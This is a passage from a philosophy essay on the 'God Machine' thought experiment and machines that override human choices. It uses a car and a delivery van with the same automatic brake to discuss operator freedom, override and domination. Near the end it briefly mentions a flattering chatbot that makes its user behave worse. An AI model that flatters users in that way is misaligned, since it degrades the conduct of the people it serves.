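Harris also complained that the machine would have prevented people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from smaller ones. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about parents who tormented their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". This is a strong reply, because it seems that victims should not have to suffer for the sake of their torturers' freedom.

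The two sides disagree less about virtue than they appear to. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that the machine is not a moral enhancement, since it does not improve anyone's motives. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that a person who cannot act on immoral motives may still have them. A would-be murderer who forgets his plan may still hate his neighbour just as much. The machine therefore produces better outcomes without making people better, and the dispute is about what those outcomes are worth.

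Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, raises the difficulty that since everybody in this world knows the machine exists, nobody seems able to give warranted praise for not committing a murder. Frankfurt's argument may still show that a peaceful man deserves some credit, but neither he nor his neighbours can tell whether he is peaceful or the machine has intervened. A driver can at least feel her car brake for her, and if the car also counts these interventions, she can find out how much of her good record is her own.

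Sparrow objects to the power the God Machine has over people. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that the God Machine similarly dominates everyone, including people it never acts on, because the techniques that stop a murderer could control anybody's motives. He contrasts this with moral education, in which the teacher must be prepared to justify what she teaches and the pupil may answer back.

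Sparrow concludes that the machine removes people's freedom altogether, which seems too strong. Police also have great power over innocent people, and citizens deal with that by controlling the police. Persson and Savulescu similarly suggest that a democratically elected assembly should regularly review which acts the machine prevents. But they add that some acts should be on the list irrevocably, and that the machine should interfere with assembly members who are about to decide otherwise. People living under the machine could then no longer challenge its most important rules, which makes Sparrow's comparison with the slave much harder to reject.

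Harris's objection hardly applies to most systems that monitor operators, because they correct lapses rather than wicked choices. A driver who fails to see a queue of traffic is not exercising a freedom to fall. Harris himself pointed out that moral enhancement would do little about negligence and idiocy, and he welcomed the prospect of more alert pilots and long-distance drivers. Sparrow's objection applies more widely, because a manufacturer that can change a car's software overnight has some power over every driver who owns one, even if it has only used its updates to improve the brakes.

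### The same brake in two vehicles

Suppose a private car and a delivery van have the same automatic braking system. The car's owner chose it for this feature and set the system to brake late because she dislikes false alarms. She can override it by pressing the accelerator hard. After it brakes, she sees a message that she had been looking away from the road for three seconds. The delivery firm has set the van's system to brake early and disabled the override. Each time it brakes, the driver loses points, and nobody tells him why it braked.

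Both vehicles stop before they reach the queue. The car serves its owner's aims, and she may learn from the message to put her phone away. The van driver doesn't want to hit anyone either, so the brake serves one of his aims too. But the firm's setting has replaced his judgment about how closely he can safely follow, and the main thing he can learn is how to avoid losing points.

Three questions are useful to ask about any such system: who set the goal, whether the operator can override the machine, and whether she learns from it. The same system can do well on one and badly on another. Ulysses set his own goal when he had himself tied to the mast, but he could not then free himself. A learner in a dual-control car does not decide what she has to learn and cannot overrule her instructor in an emergency, but she becomes a better driver.

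The goal also doesn't always have to be the operator's own. Legislators required automatic braking partly to protect people outside the car. A driver who doesn't care about pedestrians is entitled, like other citizens, to a say in the law and to a hearing when the system goes wrong, but he can't complain that the brake doesn't reflect his values.

The claim that machines help people act better is mostly about effects, while the worry that operators become mere components is about how the people who run a system treat them. Both can therefore be true of the same machine. The van's brake prevents accidents, but it is part of an arrangement that disregards the driver. A flattering chatbot, by contrast, may leave its user entirely in charge and still make her behave worse.

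The two views do conflict when a machine can help only by overriding what the person wants at the time. A car that won't start for a drunk driver has to stay off even when he insists he is fine. That conflict is easier to accept because it is brief, he can explain himself the next morning, and he might well have chosen the device when he was sober. The delivery firm can't excuse ignoring its drivers in the same way, because its brake would stop the van just as quickly if the firm read their explanations before taking away their points.
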